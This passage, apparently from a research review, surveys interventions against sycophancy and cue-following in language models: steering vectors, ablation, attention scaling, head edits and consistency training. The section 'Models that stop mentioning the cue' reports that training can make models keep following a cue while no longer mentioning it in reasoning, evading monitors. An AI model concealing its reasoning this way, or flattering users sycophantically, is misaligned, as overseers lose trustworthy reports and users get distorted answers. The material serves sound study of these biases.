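Steering also makes some correct answers wrong, which reduces the gain. Qwen followed the cue on 3,677 prompts and resisted it on 11,906, so at these rates steering would restore about 740 correct answers and lose about 620. In Llama it would restore about 440 and lose about 240. When the prompt contained no cue, steering lowered accuracy to between 94% and 98% on questions that the models had originally answered correctly. If only one prompt in ten contained a cue, constant steering would lose more correct answers than it restored in all five models.

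Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest steering only when a detector finds signs of the bias. Their October study contains a possible detector. In five models, certain heads' attention to the cued letter distinguished caving to the cue from resisting it, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. But the researchers already knew which letter the cue favoured, and a head may attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it.

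Making a model more confident is not a dependable alternative. Gupta and colleagues found 13 settings in which steering changed a model's confidence while keeping its accuracy high. Higher confidence went with less caving in seven and more caving in six.

### One steering vector or two

If two biases have different directions, a developer can steer along each at its own strength. Baez and colleagues tried this with factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular. They rejected any setting where more than 10% of replies were neither clearly sycophantic nor clearly resistant, which they took as a sign of damage.

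With a single vector computed from both kinds of conversation, the lowest sycophancy rates were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With two vectors, they were 9% and 7%.

Part of this improvement comes from having more settings to choose from. Steering with two separate strengths can do nearly everything that one combined vector can, so its best result should be at least as good. Each trial tested only about 100 conversations of each kind, so the difference for facts is about two conversations per trial, although the researchers averaged five trials. The best pair of strengths may differ between facts and opinions, in which case a developer would have to know which kind of conversation was under way. Baez and colleagues did not try two vectors in Gemma, where the directions are closely aligned and a second vector would add little.

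The cosine between two directions also affects how far a joint correction must move the activations. The following calculation is not in any of the papers. Suppose that correcting each of two biases means lowering the projection on its direction by p. The shortest step that does both has the length

p √(2 / (1 + cos(d₁, d₂)))

Suppose that correcting each of two biases requires changing the projection of the model's activations onto that bias's direction by p. If the two directions coincide, a single step of length p corrects both. For suggested and earlier answers, the shortest step that corrects both is 1.20p in Gemma, where the cosine between the directions is 0.40, and 1.63p in Llama, where it is −0.25. A longer step is more likely to spoil other answers. This calculation may overstate the problem, because it assumes that each bias depends only on the projection onto its own direction.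 In the July experiments, correcting a bias with another bias's direction recovered about three quarters as many answers as correcting it with its own.

### Steering that also reduces correct agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether steering a model against sycophancy also makes it reject correct statements. It tested Llama-3-8B on both sides of 25 topics, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". Each prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation, stated one side as the user's view, and asked whether the model agreed. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, the model usually agreed with both sides.

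Buchan subtracted the mean activation before agreement from the mean activation before disagreement, and added the resulting direction to the residual stream at layer 8. Agreement fell by 89% on the seven sycophantic topics. Agreement with correct facts, including that the Earth is round, also fell. The drop was 14% for facts where agreement had started at a level similar to that on the sycophantic topics, and 20% over all the correct facts tested.

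Steering did more damage with a neutral prompt than in the casual setting. With the neutral prompt, the model agreed with the statements on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time, so there was hardly any sycophancy to correct. Yet steering at half the strength lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% at the same strength in the casual setting.

The choice of which groups to compare probably explains much of this. Buchan compared agreement in general with disagreement, so the direction represents every kind of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with a group of replies that included genuine agreement, and steering along their direction hardly changed genuine agreement. Sycophantic and genuine agreement also occupied largely different dimensions in Buchan's experiment, but the steering direction overlapped about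 equally with both.

Gupta and colleagues' directions from July could have the same fault, because they also come from comparing answers that agree with the cue with answers that don't. The researchers dropped the questions where the cue was right. Steering on those questions would show whether the correction also makes a model reject good suggestions.

### Why an ablation damaged the first token

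Ablation can remove more of an effect than steering does. Armstrong's ablation of the commitment direction removed most of the coupling between two answers. But in Gemma-2-27B it also raised perplexity on ordinary text to 15.4 times its normal value and lowered accuracy on MMLU by 23 points. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

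Most of the damage came from ablating the first token of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In many models it attends to the first token, known as the *attention sink*, where some activations are extremely large. Armstrong's ablation moved every token to an average computed from ordinary text, but that average excluded the first token. The ablation could therefore give the first token an abnormal value for its position and disrupt the many heads that depend on it.

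When Armstrong left the first token out of the ablation, Gemma-2-27B's perplexity rose by 10% instead of 1,440%. In the other 18 instruction-tuned models it rose by at most 1.3%, and the ablation still removed at least 86% of the coupling. A weaker ablation, or one in fewer layers, did not solve the problem in the worst-affected models.

This does not fully explain why the ablation damaged some models more than others. The damage was greatest in models whose commitment direction aligned with the direction along which activations on ordinary text vary most. How far the ablation moved the first token did not predict the damage.

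Perplexity also does not reliably detect damage to the answers themselves. When the commitment direction was removed but the first token was left unchanged, perplexity in Qwen3-1.7B rose by only 0.3%, but 40% of its answers to standalone questions switched between Yes and No. In Qwen3-4B, 34% switched. In 16 of the 19 models, at least 90% of the answers stayed the same. The commitment direction apparently carries part of a model's general tendency to say Yes or No, so removing it changes answers even when there is no earlier answer.

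Removing the coupling may not be desirable, since some of it can reflect reasonable inferences. Armstrong did not test the ablation on tasks that require consistency between turns.

### Turning down attention to the cue

Attention scaling changes how much a model attends to the cue's text. In October, Gupta and colleagues multiplied Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's suggestion by a factor λ in every layer. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 prevents the model from attending to the suggestion.

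| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | Without the cue's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion: model gives the suggested answer | 84% | 31% | 14% |
| Correct suggestion: model gives the correct answer | 98% | 67% | 57% |

In the last column, the first row's value comes from prompts without a cue, and the second row's comes from λ = 0. Scaling to a tenth removed 75% of the caving that wrong suggestions had added, and 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% and 60%. The losses in accuracy are unsurprising, because the method doesn't take into account whether the suggestion is right.

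These figures give a rough estimate of when ignoring users' suggestions improves accuracy. Without the suggestion's influence, Gemma answers 57% of the questions correctly. With the suggestion at full strength, it is right 98% of the time when the user is right and at most 16% of the time when the user is wrong. Following users therefore gives more correct answers than ignoring them if users are right more often than a threshold between 50% and 58%, depending on how often Gemma is right when the user is wrong. The threshold would be higher for a stronger model.

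The method also requires knowing where the cue is. In Gemma-2-2b, the main writer head can help locate it. When the researchers hid the text that this head attended to, the model returned to its correct free-form answers.

Blocking a model's attention to some of the text can also stop it from abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers blocked attention to the objection and to a scripted assistant reply after it, in six middle layers. The share of correct answers abandoned fell from 37% to zero in Llama and from 36% to 1% in Gemma-2-2b. Blocking attention to the same text in random sets of six layers made no difference. But the method would also prevent a good objection from influencing the model.

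### How much a suggestion should count

The experiments define a cue as text that carries no evidence. Outside the laboratory, a user who says "I think the answer is D" may well know something. Suppose that a user picks the right one of four options with probability π, spreads any errors evenly over the other three, and draws on information that the model lacks. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion should then raise the log-odds of D against each other option by

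Δ = log(3π / (1 − π))

The right shift is zero for a user who guesses (π = 0.25), 1.1 for one who is right half the time, and 3.3 for one who is right 90% of the time. An intervention that always reduces the shift to zero treats every user as a guesser, and would also weaken the effect of corrections from reliable sources, as the intervention in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* did. Gupta and colleagues cite two other papers on this problem, one by Ma and others on preserving a model's ability to update and one by He and others on steering attention away from pressure and towards evidence.

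A model's own earlier answer, unlike a user's suggestion, should usually have almost no effect on its next answer. Seeing the earlier answer adds no information if the model would reach it again from the same question. The exception is an answer that came from reasoning or a search that the model can no longer see. A good correction would therefore remove most of the pull of an earlier answer, but adjust the pull of a suggestion to match the user's reliability.

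### Editing the heads that choose an option

Sun and colleagues based a correction on the options instead of the cue. They found that simple probes could distinguish the tokens of the correct option from those of the option a persuasive passage promoted. The decision heads receive this information but don't use it well enough to keep the passage from swaying the answer.

A head converts the vector h at each token into a *key*, W h, and compares it with a query from the last token to decide how much attention the token gets. The researchers replaced this key with

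W h + B(Aᵀh)

where Aᵀ extracts two numbers from h, and B turns them into a change to the key. They trained only A and B, on questions with known answers, so that attention shifted from the promoted option to the correct one. A second part of the training penalised changes to answers on prompts without persuasion.

On new questions, the edit raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points in the four models. It preserved 95% to 96% of the correct answers the models gave without persuasion. Reversing the sign of the edit lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. Applying the same training to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

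The edit had larger side effects in a second task, in which the models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an instruction to favour it. The edit reduced how often the models chose that document by 29 to 47 percentage points, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no document contained such an instruction.

Because the training passages always promoted a wrong option, the edit may have learned to penalise whichever option a passage promotes. Testing the edit on passages that promote the correct option would show whether it follows the model's own knowledge. The edit might also work differently when a fabricated earlier answer comes after the options, because the fabricated answer would leave intact any information in the options' vectors about which one is correct, and the edited heads could use that information.

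### Training on outputs and on activations

Consistency training changes the weights, so nothing has to intervene while the model runs. BCT, the original method, trains on outputs. Let x be a prompt with a cue, and y the reply that the original model wrote to the same prompt without it. The loss for one prompt is

L = −log P(y | x)

which falls as the model becomes more likely to write y despite the cue. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares internal states instead:

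L = mean of ‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

Here h(x) is the residual stream on the cued prompt, and h₀(x₀) is the original model's residual stream on the prompt without the cue. The mean is taken over layers and over the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. Imran, Gupta and colleagues report in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) that the two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in Irpan and colleagues' tests.

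*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more methods, one that matches the activations inside the multilayer perceptrons and one that matches each head's attention weights. Across five models, attention training scored 0.019 on held-out sycophancy data from the BCT benchmark and perceptron training scored 0.19, both substantially better than training on outputs. The original activation method did best on a second test with biased MMLU questions.

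The score is a "BRR ratio", which the main text of the paper does not define. It is probably the share of the original bias that remains, since an untrained model scores 1.00 and BRR is the usual abbreviation for the benchmark's biased reasoning rate. If so, attention training left about 2% of the bias. A single ratio can't show whether the earlier-answer bias fell as much as the others. The result also depends on the test, since Gautam and colleagues report that none of the methods worked on another sycophancy benchmark, from Anthropic.

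Training on outputs can transfer poorly to the earlier-answer bias, as Chua and colleagues also found with GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues trained two models on Wrong Argument prompts and tested them on six biases, using very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average bias on the five untrained cues fell. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the earlier-answer bias increased, and the average bias on the untrained cues did not fall.

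A separate representation of earlier answers could explain this, but so could the format, because the earlier-answer cue was the only one of the six that involved more than one turn of conversation. Training on other multi-turn prompts that contain no earlier answer to the question would help distinguish the two explanations.

Gautam and colleagues also compared how each kind of training shifted the activations of Gemma-3-4B on 300 sycophancy prompts. The three methods that match internal states produced similar shifts. Output training produced a shift that was unrelated to these at the outputs of the attention heads and perceptrons, and that pointed partly in the opposite direction in deeper layers. Yet blocking any of the four shifts in the residual stream of the middle layers removed nearly all of its effect, so all four acted through that stream. As with the bias directions, different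 changes to the activations can reduce the same behaviour.

### Models that stop mentioning the cue

Training on outputs can hide a bias instead of removing it. The target replies come from prompts without a cue, so they never mention one. A model that learns to imitate them may stop mentioning the cue in its reasoning but still follow it, which would make the bias harder for a human or an automated monitor to notice.

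Imran and colleagues found evidence of this. When a cue had switched the answer, replies were substantially less likely to mention the cue after BCT, in both models and on both trained and untrained biases. A control model trained the same way but without cues in its prompts mentioned cues about as often as before.

Some of the decline could occur because the training worked. The researchers compared one reply with the cue to one without it, and on hard questions the two answers can differ by chance. If training removes most of the switches that the cue causes, a larger share of the remaining switches are accidental, and there is no reason for those replies to mention the cue. But this can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the cues left out of its training as much as before but mentioned them less often.

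Their alternative, *rate matching*, rewards only the final answers. The model writes 128 replies to a question with the cue and 128 without it. If p is the share of replies that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent, each reply to the cued prompt earns

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the reply gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a reply that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns 0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The reasoning doesn't enter the formula, so the model can mention the cue freely.

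Rate matching reduced the trained bias less than BCT did. It reduced untrained biases as much as BCT in Llama and more in GPT-OSS-20B. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but more than 16,000 replies to those 64 questions had to be generated.

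Training on activations could hide a bias in the same way, because the model's internal states contain no trace of a cue when the prompt has none. Imran and colleagues raised this concern but tested only training on outputs.

### Which choices depend on shared representations

If a developer knows about two cues, consistency training can include examples of both, and the poor transfer to earlier answers is reason enough to include them. Whether the two cues share a representation therefore matters little. It matters more for cues that nobody has thought to include, because training can reduce their effect only if it transfers to them.

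Whether one steering direction can correct several biases depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction might work for the four biases whose directions are similar, while Llama's directions for the same biases rarely predict one another's errors. Steering still transfers between biases in both models, so the easiest first step is to test one direction on every cue, including correct cues, before computing more directions.

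Heads can be edited at an early or a late stage. The late-stage decision heads carry much of the effect of several cues, so one edit there could reduce all of these effects. But the model also uses these heads to choose an option when there is no cue, and editing them can't easily separate the effect of a suggestion from that of an earlier answer. Editing the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in earlier layers could weaken the effect of suggestions without changing other answers, but nobody has shown whether an earlier answer acts through the same heads.

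If the same attention heads represent both the model's earlier answer and a user's suggestion, a developer could not remove the pull of the earlier answer at those heads without also making the model less responsive to users who are right. Separate representations would take more work to correct, but developers could then give each cue an appropriate amount of influence.
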